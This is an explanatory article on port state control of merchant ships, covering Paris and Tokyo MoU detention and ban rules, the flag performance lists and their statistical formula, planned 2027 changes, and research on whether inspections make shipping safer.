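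- The flag state, or a recognised organisation acting for it, must approve the voyage and issue certificates for that trip only.
- The company must show a written repair contract, and the yard must normally be able to start within seven days of the ship's arrival.
- The ship sails empty and does no business on the way, though officers may exceptionally let it keep cargo that is already aboard.
- The authority at the repair port must agree beforehand to receive the ship, and must report its arrival to Antwerp.

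The yard can be outside the Paris region, but the ship then faces another inspection at its first port in the region after the repairs. The officers also warn the master that missing the appointment may lead to a ban.

An owner who thinks a detention was wrong can appeal under the port state's national law. Under the EU directive an appeal does not suspend the detention, so most owners have good reason to make the repair before contesting the detention. A successful appeal can still help, because the detention may otherwise count towards a ban. If a port state withdraws a detention that counted towards a ban, it must immediately tell the state that imposed the ban.

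Officers do not detain a ship for accidental damage suffered on the way to port if the master or owner has taken the required steps, which the British rules list. Deficiencies marked as accidental damage also don't affect the ship's risk profile.

### How one port uses another's findings

All of this depends on THETIS, the database that EMSA runs for the Paris authorities. It combines each ship's particulars, certificates, port calls and past inspection reports, and gives officers a daily list of ships due for inspection. Under the 2024 directive, EU states must send each ship's actual arrival and departure times within three hours. Inspectors' reports follow as soon as they are complete.

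Officers record action codes so that the next port can follow up on their findings. If officers in Antwerp assign code 15 to a fault, officers at the next port can see what the crew still has to repair. Code 46 makes the ship eligible for an additional inspection once its expected arrival time at the repair port has passed, and code 21 does the same after three months. A ban appears on the ship's page. If an authority learns that a banned ship has changed its name or company, it must tell the state that imposed the ban, which then informs all the others.

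Much of this information is public. Anyone can look up a ship's inspections, download the results in bulk or use the calculators on the Paris MoU's website to work out a ship's profile. A charterer choosing between two old bulk carriers can therefore see which is more likely to be detained.

### How a ship earns a ban

The detention in Antwerp is the *Calder*'s second in 36 months, so it now has six points. If Italian officers detain it again in Ravenna in June 2027, whether it is banned depends on its flag. Under the current rule, according to shipinspection.eu's *What are the criteria for refusal of access*, a ship under a Black List flag is banned after its third detention in 36 months, and a ship under a Grey List flag after its third in 24 months. The rule has no such trigger for ships under White List flags.

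The *Calder*'s three detentions fall within 25 months, so under Vanuatu's flag it is banned. Under a Grey List flag it would escape the ban by a month, because the Spanish detention of May 2025 would be too old to count. Authorities go by the flag the ship was flying at its latest detention, so the owner could have avoided the ban by moving to a better register before the Ravenna detention, but not by moving afterwards.

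The ban starts when the ship leaves Ravenna with its faults repaired, and covers every port and anchorage in the Paris region except those of its own flag state. A banned ship may still enter in an emergency, to reduce the risk of pollution or to have faults repaired. A real ship, the *Roger*, was banned after Spain detained it in Barcelona in October 2014. PortNews' *M/V Roger refused access to the Paris MoU region* (2014) reports that the detention was the ship's third in 36 months under the flag of Moldova, then on the Black List, and that the ban was its first.

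The bans get longer each time:

- The first lasts at least three months.
- The second lasts at least twelve. A detention that counted towards the first ban can count again, so a ship just back from a ban may need only one more detention to earn another.
- Any detention after the second ban brings a third, whatever the flag and however much time has passed. It lasts at least 24 months, and becomes permanent unless by then the ship has a White List flag, an acceptable recognised organisation and a high-performing company.
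- A detention after the third ban means permanent exclusion.

The state that imposed a ban lifts it only if the company applies, pays for an expanded inspection, and produces a statement from the flag state that the ship complies with the conventions. The flag administration must issue this statement itself and can't delegate it to a recognised organisation, which stops the owner from looking for a more lenient surveyor.

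Authorities can also ban a ship that breaks the terms of its detention, either by sailing without permission or by failing to go to the agreed repair yard. A single offence is enough for a ban, whatever the ship's flag.

The Paris authorities imposed 45 bans from 2023 to 2025: 33 for repeated detentions, 11 for failing to call at the agreed repair yard and one for leaving port while detained. Panama's ships received seven, the most of any flag, though Panama also has one of the largest fleets. Ships from Cameroon, Palau, and Saint Kitts and Nevis received six each. Liberia, which is on the White List, had two, both for failing to call at the repair yard. Panama is now also on the White List, so its six bans for repeated detentions presumably date from when it was on a lower list.

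Bans used to be more common. IIMS, a professional body for marine surveyors, reports 83 bans from 2017 to 2019 in *Paris MoU annual report 2019 shows port state detention rate is down*, including 76 for repeated detentions and six for failing to go to a repair yard. Bans for repeated detentions have since fallen by more than half, even though officers now detain a larger share of the ships they inspect. One possible reason is that fewer flags are on the Black List than before the pandemic, so fewer ships face the 36-month count. Bans for missing a repair yard have become more common, although numbers this small can change a lot by chance.

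### Tokyo and the United States

The Tokyo regime has used the same three risk profiles as Paris since 2014, but its officers return much sooner, after two to four months for high-risk ships, five to eight for standard-risk ships and nine to eighteen for low-risk ships. A ship with four or more points is high risk, and it gains a point for each inspection in the past 36 months that found more than five deficiencies. A badly kept ship can therefore become high risk largely because of its own inspection record, which is hardly possible under the current Paris table.

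The Tokyo authorities are milder with ships that are detained repeatedly. They have relied on publicity and extra inspections instead of a region-wide ban. They publish a list of under-performing ships, and in January 2026 they began publishing quarterly lists of the best and worst companies, according to the Tokyo MOU. They also have a panel that reviews disputed detentions.

The Tokyo database is in Moscow, run under Russia's transport ministry. Its direct link to THETIS is "temporarily suspended", probably because the Paris authorities suspended Russia's membership in May 2022. Officers in Rotterdam can still find Asian inspection results through Equasis, a public database that both regions use, but it takes an extra step.

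The United States also rewards the best ships. Its Coast Guard started QUALSHIP 21 (Quality Shipping for the 21st Century) in 2001. A foreign ship can qualify if it has a clean record in American ports, its company and classification society perform well, and its flag has a very low detention rate over three years. It then gets a certificate and fewer or lighter inspections. Europe's low-risk profile gives owners much the same benefit, but without a certificate to show customers. In both systems a well-run ship under a poor flag does not qualify, which is hard on its owner but gives them a reason to switch to a better flag.

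### What changes in July 2027

EU states have until July 2027 to put the 2024 directive into national law. The Paris committee wants its own changes to take effect at the same time, on 6 July, according to the trade outlet MarineLink. Lists of high-, medium- and low-performing flags, calculated by a new method, will replace the White, Grey and Black Lists.

In the new points table, a risky ship type will add one point instead of two. One new point will be added if any inspection in the past 36 months found more than six deficiencies, and another if any found more than two under the environmental conventions. A flag on the low-performance list will add two points, with no milder band. The threshold will stay at five, but three of the ten possible points will depend on the ship's own record, compared with one of nine today.

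On its first arrival in Antwerp, the *Calder* would score four under the new table if Vanuatu were on the low-performance list, with one point for type, one for age and two for the flag. That would make it standard risk. A single inspection with seven deficiencies would put it back in the high-risk group. The new table seems fairer than the present one, which treats a well-kept old bulk carrier and a neglected one alike if they share a flag and a company.

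The new rules on bans remove the exemption for ships with good flags. Ships on the high- and medium-performance lists will be banned after a third detention within 24 months. For ships on the low-performance list, the period will remain 36 months. A ship on that list will therefore still be able to avoid a ban by moving to a better register before its third detention, but only if its three detentions are spread over more than 24 months, as the *Calder*'s are. Ships that leave port in breach of a detention order or fail to go to the repair yard will be banned for at least twelve months, whereas the current procedure sets no minimum.

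In other ways the directive is more lenient. It lets authorities lift a ban based on documents and leave the expanded inspection until the ship's next port call. A ship with a high-performance flag and an EU-recognised classification society can also return after 24 months in some cases where the current rules would ban it permanently.

The directive also adds conventions on ballast water, wreck removal and ship recycling to the list that EU officers enforce. It allows states to inspect large foreign fishing vessels under a separate, voluntary scheme. On 1 January 2028, the Tokyo authorities will adopt calculation methods for flags and recognised organisations that match the new Paris ones.

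## How is a flag put on the blacklist, and what follows?

Two of the *Calder*'s five points come from its flag, because Vanuatu is on the Black List. Each year the Paris authorities add up the inspections and detentions of each flag's ships over the past three calendar years, and sort the flags into White, Grey and Black Lists. A small register with only 31 inspections can have a high detention rate after two or three unlucky visits, so the authorities test whether a flag has more detentions than chance would explain, instead of ranking flags by detention rate alone.

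The test starts from an allowed detention rate, or yardstick, which the Paris committee has set at 7 per cent. The Paris MoU's *Explanatory note* (2026) gives two limits:

- A flag is black above Np + 0.5 + z√(Np(1 − p)) detentions.
- A flag is white below Np − 0.5 − z√(Np(1 − p)) detentions.

N is the number of inspections and p is 0.07, so Np is the number of detentions expected at a 7 per cent rate. The square root is the standard deviation, which measures how much the count would typically vary by chance. With z at 1.645, a flag whose true rate was 7 per cent would exceed the upper limit about one time in twenty and fall below the lower limit about as often. The 0.5 is a small correction because detentions come in whole numbers. A flag between the two limits is grey.

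Panama's ships had 5,731 inspections from 2023 to 2025. Seven per cent of that is 401, and the allowance for luck is 1.645 times the standard deviation of 19.3, or about 32. Adding the allowance and the 0.5 to 401 gives an upper limit of 433, and subtracting them gives a lower limit of 369. Officers detained Panamanian ships 338 times, so Panama is white, though 31 more detentions would have made it grey. Tanzania's ships had 205 inspections, which gives an upper limit of 21. Officers detained them 59 times, so Tanzania is black.

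The allowance for luck matters much more for small flags. Tunisia had five detentions in 31 inspections, a rate of 16 per cent, but it is grey because its upper limit is very slightly above five. A flag with 72 inspections or fewer can't be white if it has even one detention. India is grey with one detention in 45 inspections, about 2 per cent, while Panama is white at 5.9 per cent, because so few inspections are weak evidence of how good or bad a flag is. Below 50 inspections the lower limit is negative, so by the formula even a flag with no detentions can't be white. Poland and Canada are in this position and are white anyway, apparently because they had no detentions.

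### How black is black?

The authorities also give each flag an excess factor, which shows how far it is beyond the limits. To calculate it, they raise the yardstick in steps of three percentage points and recalculate the black limit each time. A flag exactly on the black limit for a 7 per cent yardstick has an excess factor of 1, a flag on the limit for a 10 per cent yardstick has a factor of 2, and so on.

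Belize had 35 detentions in 259 inspections. For that many inspections, the black limit is 25.4 detentions at a yardstick (the allowed detention rate) of 7 per cent, 34.3 at 10 per cent and 43.1 at 13 per cent. Belize exceeded the second limit by 0.7, which is 0.08 of the 8.8 gap between the second and third limits, so its excess factor is 2.08, matching the published figure. Tanzania's excess factor is 6.55, so it would be on the Black List even at a yardstick of 22 per cent.

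A factor between 1 and 2 counts as medium risk, between 2 and 3 as medium to high, between 3 and 4 as high, and above 4 as very high. With one fewer detention, Belize would have had a factor of about 1.96 and counted as medium risk. Every ship on its register would then have had one point less in its risk profile.

### The lists of July 2026

The current Paris lists contain 40 white, 19 grey and 10 black flags, and are valid until 6 July 2027. The black flags, from least bad to worst, are Saint Kitts and Nevis, Palau, Togo, Guinea-Bissau, Belize, Vanuatu, Viet Nam, Comoros, Tanzania and Cameroon. Over the three years, their ships accounted for about 5 per cent of inspections and a fifth of detentions.

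The Black List used to be longer, with 18 flags in the 2010 results, according to PortNews' *Paris MOU announces new targeting lists* (2011), and 10 in the 2014 results, according to Maritime Professional's *Paris MoU Approves New Performance Lists* (2015). Large flags can also move between lists. Panama dropped from white to grey in 2023 and was still grey in July 2024, according to Kaikoumu's *The Paris MoU Committee approved at its 57th meeting the 2023 inspection*.

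The Tokyo authorities use the same formula and the same 7 per cent, but call their lists high, medium and low performance. The Tokyo MOU's *Flag Performance List*, valid from July 2026, has 32 high, 19 medium and 15 low flags. Seven flags are at the bottom in both regions: Belize, Cameroon, Comoros, Palau, Saint Kitts and Nevis, Tanzania and Togo. Some others do very differently in the two regions:

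| Flag | Paris list | Paris detentions | Tokyo list | Tokyo detentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viet Nam | Black | 9 of 44 | High | 96 of 2,470 |
| Vanuatu | Black | 48 of 339 | Medium | 12 of 111 |
| Sierra Leone | Grey | 10 of 172 | Low | 163 of 1,197 |
| South Korea | Grey | 9 of 219 | High | 41 of 3,069 |
| Netherlands | White | 46 of 2,610 | Medium | 19 of 298 |
| Sweden | White | 1 of 312 | Medium | 2 of 43 |

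Sweden's rank on the Tokyo list is mostly due to chance, because so few Swedish ships were inspected there. The Dutch result is harder to explain that way, because officers in the Tokyo region detained Dutch ships more than three times as often as officers in the Paris region did. A flag's ships in Asia are mostly different from its ships in Europe, and different officers inspect them. So a flag's rank describes its ships on certain routes and is only a rough guide to how well its administration works.

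### What a black listing costs

The official consequences of blacklisting are the extra points, which can double how often ships are inspected, and the stricter rule on bans. Of the 33 ships that the Paris authorities banned for repeated detentions from 2023 to 2025, 26 flew flags that are now on the Black List.

The lists also affect a flag's reputation. A good place on them "is regarded as an industry standard", according to gCaptain's *American flag turns gray*, and registries advertise it. In July 2026 the Cyprus Union of Shipowners said that the new list confirmed the "exceptional quality" of the Cypriot flag, which was 22nd of the 40 white flags (Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus retains position on Paris MoU White List*, 2026). Sierra Leone's registry said that four fewer detentions would have put it on the white list (Ship Management International's *Sierra Leone Flag moves closer to Paris MoU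 White List in latest rankings*). That is correct under the formula, but the flag is on the low list in the Tokyo region, where its ships have seven times as many inspections as in the Paris region.

Governments also watch the lists. In 2020 a deputy head of Russia's maritime agency warned colleagues that the Russian flag might lose its white status, according to PortNews' *Rosmorrechflot warns about Russia’s risk to move from White to Grey list* (2020). The flag has since moved to the grey list. The system is roughly meant to create this kind of pressure. SWZ Maritime's *Netherlands loses runner-up spot on port state control performance list to Italy* (2023) describes a grey listing as a possible incentive to improve.

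There is less evidence that a bad flag costs an owner money in the market. The International Chamber of Shipping (ICS), the shipowners' association, publishes its own table of flags, which uses the Paris and Tokyo rankings of surveyors (*Shipping Industry Flag State Performance Table*, 2022). In April 2026 it told an IMO sub-committee about the latest edition (*Shipping Industry Flag State Performance Table (2025-2026)*, 2026). The insurer Steamship Mutual sent the new Paris lists to its members in July (*Paris MoU Annual Report 2025 Published*, 2026). Owners and insurers clearly read the lists, but this doesn't show that insurers charge higher premiums for ships under black flags, or that charterers pay less for them.

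### Auditing the flag and ranking the surveyors

The audit required for low-risk status is part of the IMO's Member State Audit Scheme. Auditors from other countries check whether a state has put the conventions into its own law, and how it supervises its ships and the surveyors who act for it. The scheme was voluntary at first and became compulsory in 2016.

The audit requirement is easy to meet. A regulation from the European Commission (2010) requires the flag state only to confirm in writing that a final audit report exists and, where relevant, that it has submitted a plan to correct what the auditors found. A state can therefore meet the requirement even if its report is bad. All 40 flags on the current White List meet it, so the requirement currently excludes no flag that would otherwise qualify.

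The authorities rank recognised organisations with the same formula, but use a yardstick of 2 per cent, steps of one percentage point and a minimum of 60 inspections. They count only the detentions for which an officer held the organisation responsible. The big classification societies do very well. DNV had 26 such detentions in 18,350 inspections, and the American Bureau of Shipping had 5 in 6,270. None of the 31 organisations with enough inspections is rated very low, and only two are rated low, the Bulgarian Register of Shipping and the Hellas Naval Bureau of Shipping.

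The 2 per cent yardstick is lenient, since the average rate in 2025 was 0.43 per cent. The International Naval Surveys Bureau had 14 detentions in 539 inspections, about six times the average rate, and still has a medium rating. The results also depend heavily on whom the officer holds responsible. In the Tokyo region, officers detained ships certified by the Union Bureau of Shipping 108 times in 651 inspections, but held the organisation responsible for only 27 of those detentions.

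Since January 2026, Paris MoU officers have linked each detainable deficiency to the certificate it concerns, and so to whoever issued or endorsed that certificate, according to the MoU's *Information on new RO performance calculation*. From July 2027, the ranking will use these links instead of the officer's judgement about responsibility. This should make the ranking more consistent, but it will sometimes penalise a surveyor for a fault that appeared after an honest survey.

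### Is 7 per cent the right yardstick?

The explanatory note wrongly describes a flag above the black limit as "significantly worse than average". The limit is based on a detention rate of 7 per cent, which is higher than the average. Officers detained ships in 4.18 per cent of inspections in 2025, and in about 4 per cent over the three years. A flag can therefore be well above the average and still be on the white list. Panama is one example, and Antigua and Barbuda, at 5.4 per cent, is another.

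In 2019 the Paris MoU committee decided to base flag ratings on the average detention rate (Paris MoU, 2019), but the change will take effect only in July 2027. According to *Council Decision (EU) 2025/1146* (Council of the EU, 2025), the Commission is expected to write the new method into EU law in 2027. The cut-offs published for recognised organisations define high performance as a rate better than the average, low performance as a rate at least twice the average, and medium performance as anything in between.

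The Paris authorities say the method for organisations is consistent with the one for flags. If the cut-offs are the same, Panama and Liberia (4.4 per cent) would move from the top list to the middle one based on the 2023–2025 figures. Their ships accounted for about a quarter of all inspections in the region. If low-risk status still requires a place on the top list, none of those ships could have it.

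Using the average also has a drawback. A fixed threshold would allow every flag to become white, and would turn more flags black if standards slipped everywhere. With a moving average, flags that all get worse together keep their places. This could happen, since the detention rate in the Paris region has risen two years in a row, as the committee noted at its May meeting (Paris MoU (2026)).

### Flags too small to list

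Leaving out flags with fewer than 30 inspections is statistically defensible, but a ship under an unlisted flag gets no flag points, however bad the flag is. The Gambia has the worst excess factor on the Tokyo list, with 19 detentions in 56 inspections. It is unlisted in the Paris region, so an owner who moved the *Calder* from Vanuatu's register to the Gambia's would take two points off the ship's profile.

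From 2027, the authorities will list every recognised organisation, with separate criteria for small numbers so that a single detention won't immediately give an organisation a low rating. In the preamble to the 2024 directive, the European Parliament and Council also ask for fairness to flag states with small fleets. That should help flags such as India and Kuwait, and should stop the Gambia from getting the benefit of the doubt indefinitely.

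### Are the inspected ships typical?

The formula treats inspections as random draws from a flag's fleet, but officers inspect high-risk ships more often. Suppose a flag has 80 low-risk ships, each inspected every 30 months, and 20 high-risk ships, each inspected every six months. Over three years, officers would carry out 96 inspections of the low-risk ships and 120 of the high-risk ones, so a fifth of the fleet would account for more than half of the flag's record.

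A flag with many excellent ships may therefore look worse than it is, because its best ships hardly count towards its detention rate. Repeat visits also weaken the claim to 95 per cent certainty, since three detentions of one neglected ship count as much as detentions of three different ships. The new method doesn't solve this, because it will still compare detention rates among ships officers picked to inspect.

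The lists are rough and biased, but they are probably good enough for deciding which ship to board next. They are a much weaker measure of the quality of a national administration. The authorities seem to agree, since from 2027 they will list organisations alphabetically to underline that the list's "sole purpose" is to help select ships. The 2019 decision planned the same for flags, though registries will probably keep advertising their places on the lists.

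### Ships that move

A detention counts against the flag the ship was flying at the time. If the owner then moves the ship to another flag, the old flag gets no more detentions from it, and the new flag's record doesn't change until officers detain the ship again. A register can therefore improve its position by expelling its worst ships, even if none of them becomes safer.

Some ships in bad condition change flags. The Tokyo MOU lists 52 ships that, at some point in 2025, had been detained three or more times within twelve months, and 20 of them appear under more than one flag. One was detained under the flags of Belize, Panama and Tanzania, and under two different names. A ship keeps its own detention record when it changes flags, because the databases identify it by a permanent IMO number.

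## Has port state control made shipping safer?

Port state control has probably made shipping safer, but the evidence is uneven. After one inspection, ships tend to have fewer faults at the next, and a large statistical study found that inspections affect the risk of the worst accidents. The strongest evidence concerns the oil that tankers used to pump into the sea. Inspections have done less for seafarers, who need ports to let them ashore as well as check their ships.

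The White, Grey and Black Lists can't settle whether port state control has made shipping safer. A register can improve its place by expelling its worst ships, so researchers have to track individual ships.

### Ships after an inspection

Cariou, Mejia and Wolff (2008), in *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections*, used 4,080 records from the Swedish Maritime Administration for 1996 to 2001. They could compare an inspection with an earlier one of the same ship in 874 cases. The number of deficiencies fell by 63 per cent from one inspection to the next.

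Repairs prompted by the inspections may explain part of the fall in faults, but some of it would probably have happened anyway. A ship's condition varies from month to month, and an officer who boards in a bad month will find more faults than usual. The next officer will probably find fewer, even if the first visit changed nothing. This effect, called regression to the mean, matters here because officers return sooner to ships that did badly, so repeat inspections are likely to follow bad months. Comparing inspected ships with uninspected ones would show how much of the fall was due to the inspections, but nobody has counted the faults on uninspected ships.

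A later study by the same three researchers, *Vessels at risk and the effectiveness of Port State Control inspections* (Mejia, Cariou and Wolff, 2010), analysed 42,071 inspections in the Indian Ocean region from 2002 to 2009, more than half of them in Australia. About half of the bulk carriers that had no faults at one inspection had some at the next. The clean inspection is unlikely to have caused the later faults, so a change between two inspections doesn't by itself show what effect the first one had.

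Their data also show improvement among ships in bad condition. More than 70 per cent of gas carriers with faults had fewer at the next inspection, compared with about 55 per cent of general cargo ships. But the same kind of fault often came back. A ship with a fire safety fault at one inspection was about 17 percentage points more likely to have one at the next than a similar ship without one. The figures for faults in the ship's structure and the crew's living conditions were nearly as high. Faults in certificates persisted much less, probably because it is easier to replace a certificate than to repair a ship.

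Mejia and colleagues found that fire safety faults were especially persistent on ships more than 25 years old, which they attribute to the cost of repairs. They also suspect that some owners leave a fault alone if it is unlikely to get the ship detained. This is compatible with the Swedish result, since a ship can go from six faults to three and still be among the worst in the harbour. Inspections do seem to get ships repaired, but the estimate of 63 per cent for their effect is probably too high, and many owners seem to repair only what they have to.

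### Do inspections prevent accidents?

Knapp and Franses (2007), in *Econometric analysis on the effect of port state control inspections*, combined 183,819 inspections from several regimes with accident records from three sources, covering six years. They used logistic regression to estimate how much each factor changed the odds that a ship had an accident. They could measure an effect of inspections on "very serious" casualties (the IMO's term for accidents that destroy the ship, kill someone or cause severe pollution), but not on less serious accidents.

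If inspections prevent only one kind of accident, this is the most important kind to prevent. The result may also reflect gaps in the data. Small engine-room fires are more likely than sinkings to go unrecorded, and incomplete records make it harder to detect whether inspections prevent them.

Comparing the accident rates of inspected and uninspected ships would be misleading, because officers choose riskier ships to inspect. Suppose neglected ships have a 5 per cent chance of a serious accident each year without inspections and a 4 per cent chance with them, while well-run ships have a 1 per cent chance. If officers inspect only the neglected ships, inspected ships will have four times the accident rate of the others, even though inspections prevent a fifth of their accidents.

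Regression can correct for risk factors in the database, such as a ship's age and type, but not for a pilot's remark that something looked wrong on the bridge. If the correction is incomplete, a study will make inspections look less useful than they are, which is a reason to take a positive result seriously. A study can also be biased in the other direction, because a ship that sinks gets no more inspections. The ships with the longest inspection records will therefore include many that simply stayed afloat.

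Other changes, including the safety management code and double hulls, were making ships safer in the same years. Oil companies and other charterers also inspect ships before hiring them, which is known as vetting. An owner may repair a tanker only because a charterer would otherwise reject it. Knapp and Franses (2008), in *Econometric analysis to differentiate effects of various ship safety inspections*, tried to separate the effect of vetting from those of detention, the faults found and the time between inspections. Without such a separation, port inspections may get credit for improvements that vetting caused.

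Mejia and colleagues report a consensus that port state control played a major role in the general fall in accidents, but add that few studies have tried to measure that role. They say this is because accident records are poor, it is hard to connect the cause of an accident with something an officer wrote down months earlier, and accidents that inspections prevented leave no record.

They also point out that ports select ships that are likely to be detained, when arguably they should select ships that are likely to have accidents. Because the two groups only partly overlap, a port could be very good at finding ships to detain but only moderately good at finding ships that will have accidents.

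Better evidence would not be hard to get. Officers in the Paris region may inspect Priority II ships but don't have to, so a port could choose by lottery which of them to inspect, then compare the accident records of the inspected and uninspected ships a few years later. Serious accidents are rare, so many ports would have to take part.

### Two rules for the same tankers

The history of oil pollution offers a better comparison, because the same ships had to obey two different kinds of rule.

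Until the 1950s, a tanker that had delivered its cargo would fill some of its empty tanks with seawater as ballast, to keep the ship stable, and wash out the others with seawater. The oil clinging to the tanks mixed with the water, and the captain pumped the mixture overboard before reaching port. About 0.4 per cent of the cargo clung to the tanks, which for an average tanker came to some 400 tons a voyage. *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean* (Mitchell 1995) puts the total at a million tons or more a year, about twice as much as accidents spilled.

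MARPOL limited what a captain could discharge. Within 50 miles of a coast, and in specially protected areas, discharged water had to leave no visible trace of oil. Elsewhere a tanker could release up to 60 litres of oil per mile, but no more than one part in 15,000 of its cargo capacity over a ballast voyage. For a tanker that carries 100,000 tons, that is less than 7 tons, compared with the 400 tons that stuck to the tanks. If captains had kept to these limits, they would have ended almost all of this pollution.

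The convention also required equipment on large tankers. Those built before 1980 needed either segregated ballast tanks, which hold only seawater so that the ballast never touches oil, or crude oil washing, which cleans the cargo tanks with oil instead of water. Those built from 1980 to 1982 needed segregated tanks, and those built later needed both.

On paper, the discharge limits looked much easier to live with:

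| | Discharge limits | Required equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the industry | Careful work could save $17,000 of oil per voyage | $5 million per tanker for segregated tanks, plus $1,500 per voyage |
| Industry's view | Generally in favour | Most shipping states objected |
| How a breach came to light | Patrols at sea, or suspiciously clean tanks at a loading port | Inspection in any port, or during construction |
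| What could follow | Prosecution, often only by the flag state | Prosecution, or detention in port |

Yet Mitchell (1994), in *Regime design matters*, found much higher compliance with the equipment rules than with the discharge limits. Tanker owners mostly obeyed the equipment rules despite the expense and their earlier opposition, but broke the cheaper discharge limits that the industry had supported.

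Part of the reason may be that the captain, who could save the oil, didn't own it. Oil companies liked the limit on total discharges because they owned the cargo and wanted independent tanker owners to stop throwing it away. A captain gained nothing comparable from the extra work of saving it.

Mitchell attributes most of the difference to how the rules worked. An officer can see whether a tanker has segregated ballast tanks, and the answer is the same in every port. Detention penalises the owner at once, whereas prosecuting a discharge on the high seas depended on somebody seeing it and a flag state being willing to act. The equipment rules also needed little new administration, because surveyors already examined ships during construction. Once the tanks were built, the captain had much less oily water to get rid of, so the rules prevented most violations instead of relying on catching people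 afterwards.

The comparison is persuasive because it covers the same industry, countries and years. If tanker owners had become more careful, or governments more concerned about the environment, compliance with both rules should have improved. Port inspectors' share of the credit is less clear, because shipyards and classification societies also checked the equipment. But an owner who found a lenient surveyor still risked detention later, and a tanker that can't load or unload is worth very little. The threat of detention probably made the surveyors' work easier.

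Market power also mattered, because shipping states accepted the equipment rules largely to avoid the more expensive double hulls that the United States was proposing at the time.

A tanker with the right equipment can still pollute if the crew doesn't use it properly. The same problem arises today with the systems ships use to treat ballast water, which can carry species from one sea to another. During a campaign in the last months of 2025, officers in the Asia-Pacific region checked these systems in 6,930 inspections. The most common faults concerned how the systems were operated, according to the Tokyo MOU. Officers detained only 30 ships for faults related to the campaign. They can find a broken system but can't easily tell whether the crew ran it throughout the voyage.

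To check for oil discharges, officers still depend heavily on the ship's oil record book. A mariner interviewed by the Rainforest Journalism Fund doubted that ports had enough inspectors to check these books properly.

### Did the open registries improve?

Inspections delay ships in port, so owners find a flag less attractive if its ships are inspected often. LeClercq notes that operators will pay to register their ships under less risky flags. A register that wants their fees has a reason to keep bad ships out or make their owners repair them. If enough ports inspect ships, competition between registers should raise standards as well as lower them.

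The results for 2023 to 2025 in the Paris MoU report fit this fairly well:

| Flag | Type of register | Detentions per 100 inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | National | 1.3 |
| Norway | National | 1.3 |
| Bahamas | Open | 2.5 |
| Malta | Open | 2.8 |
| Marshall Islands | Open | 3.2 |
| Liberia | Open | 4.4 |
| Panama | Open | 5.9 |
| Tanzania | Open | 28.8 |
| Cameroon | Open | 31.9 |

The big open registries do far better than the worst flags, but not as well as Norway or Denmark. Malta, whose flag the *Erika* flew, is now comfortably on the White List.

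The points system may explain why they stopped there. A White List flag adds no points to a ship's risk profile, whether officers detain 1 per cent of the flag's ships or nearly 6 per cent. A register therefore has a strong reason to get onto the list but little official reason to keep improving once it is there, especially if stricter surveys would drive away paying customers.

These figures don't show that inspections made any register better. The large registries might have attracted newer ships for other reasons, and some of the worst ships have simply moved to Cameroon or Tanzania. Owners can also change classification societies to avoid strict controls, a practice that Mejia and colleagues say researchers had only recently begun to study. The sorting does make bad ships easier to find, since an officer who sees Cameroon's flag has good reason to go aboard. It doesn't help with ships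 that avoid inspected ports.

### Why are detentions rising in Europe?

If port state control works, one might expect detentions to fall over time. In the Paris region they did for a while, and then they rose again. The last column here comes from dividing the Paris MoU count of deficiencies by the number of inspections:

| Year | Inspections | Detention rate | Deficiencies per inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
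| 2016 | 17,849 | 3.87% | 2.4 |
| 2017 | 17,928 | 3.89% | 2.3 |
| 2018 | 17,961 | 3.20% | 2.2 |
| 2019 | 17,918 | 2.99% | 2.2 |
| 2020 | 13,169 | 2.94% | 2.2 |
| 2021 | 15,402 | 3.49% | 2.4 |
| 2022 | 17,307 | 4.27% | 2.8 |
| 2023 | 16,779 | 3.86% | 2.8 |
| 2024 | 16,509 | 4.03% | 3.0 |
| 2025 | 16,474 | 4.18% | 3.1 |

The heads of the Paris MoU say recent rates are significantly higher than before the pandemic and warn that this may mean standards are falling. But the size of the increase depends heavily on the starting year. The rate in 2025 was 40 per cent higher than in 2019, but only 8 per cent higher than in 2016.

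Officers recorded about 3.1 deficiencies per inspection in 2025, more than in any of the previous nine years. They detained one ship for every 74 deficiencies in 2019 and one for every 75 in 2025, so they don't seem to have become more willing to detain ships for a given number of deficiencies. The rise in deficiencies means that either ships have got worse or officers are finding more of their faults.

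The MoU found no single area to blame. Fire safety, structural and electrical faults, and health and welfare on board still account for large shares. Either widespread neglect or more thorough inspections could produce this pattern.

Several studies suggest that inspection results depend a great deal on who inspects the ship. Knapp and Franses (2006), in *The Global View on Port State Control*, concluded that differences in the chance of detention reflected the port states and how they treated deficiencies, and not necessarily a ship's age, size, flag, class or owner. In the Indian Ocean data, after allowing for the ship's age, type and flag, Mejia and colleagues found that a fault recorded in Australia was 9 percentage points more likely to concern fire safety than one recorded in most other countries of the region, and 7 points less likely to concern the ship's structure. Ships bound for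 Australia seem unlikely to have both worse fire equipment and sounder hulls, so Australian officers were probably looking harder for fire hazards.

Figures from Asia add to the doubt. The detention rate in the Tokyo region fell to about 3.5 per cent in 2025, while the European rate rose. But the Tokyo rate is still above its pre-pandemic level, and the Tokyo MOU reports that the number of under-performing ships has grown for three years. So the average inspection in Asia has been going better while the worst group of ships has been growing, which the detention rate alone would not show.

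The European figures are a good reason to worry about the ships, but they do not prove that port state control is failing. They are a poor measure of what would happen if the inspections stopped. Accident rates would be a better guide if researchers could separate the effect of inspections from everything else that changed.

### Wages, contracts and the way home

Labour rules are a harder test of port state control, because officers can't see much of what matters to seafarers by walking round a ship. From September to November 2024, officers in the Paris MoU region paid special attention to wages and employment agreements. They detained 30 of 3,863 ships, or 0.78 per cent, for at least one fault in these areas. The Paris MoU took this as a sign that owners mostly follow these parts of the Maritime Labour Convention.

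Officers evidently detain ships over pay about as often as they do in campaigns on more tangible subjects. In a 2011 campaign, they checked ships' structural safety and their compliance with the load line rules, which limit how deeply a ship may be loaded. The Paris MoU (2012) counted 42 detentions on these grounds in 4,386 inspections, or about 1 per cent. More ordinary faults turned up in 22 per cent of the inspections.

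Still, a low detention rate is weaker evidence that crews are paid properly than that hulls are sound. An officer can check that a seafarer has a contract, much as they can check a ship's ballast tanks, and can compare the contract with the wage account. But if the account is false, the officer may need the seafarer to say so, and a seafarer who hopes for another contract with the same company has a good reason to keep quiet. Underpayment, like an oil discharge, can therefore be hard to detect by inspection. The authorities also choose campaign subjects well in advance, which gives owners plenty of time to get their papers in order. In October 2025 the Tokyo committee had already agreed on a subject for 2027.

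Port states are another weak point, as LeClercq's account of the pandemic showed. The Maritime Labour Convention makes it optional for them to inspect ships for labour faults, but requires them to help seafarers go home when their contracts end. Yet by December 2020 only 45 IMO member states had designated seafarers as key workers, and about 200,000 seafarers were still stuck at sea in May 2021.

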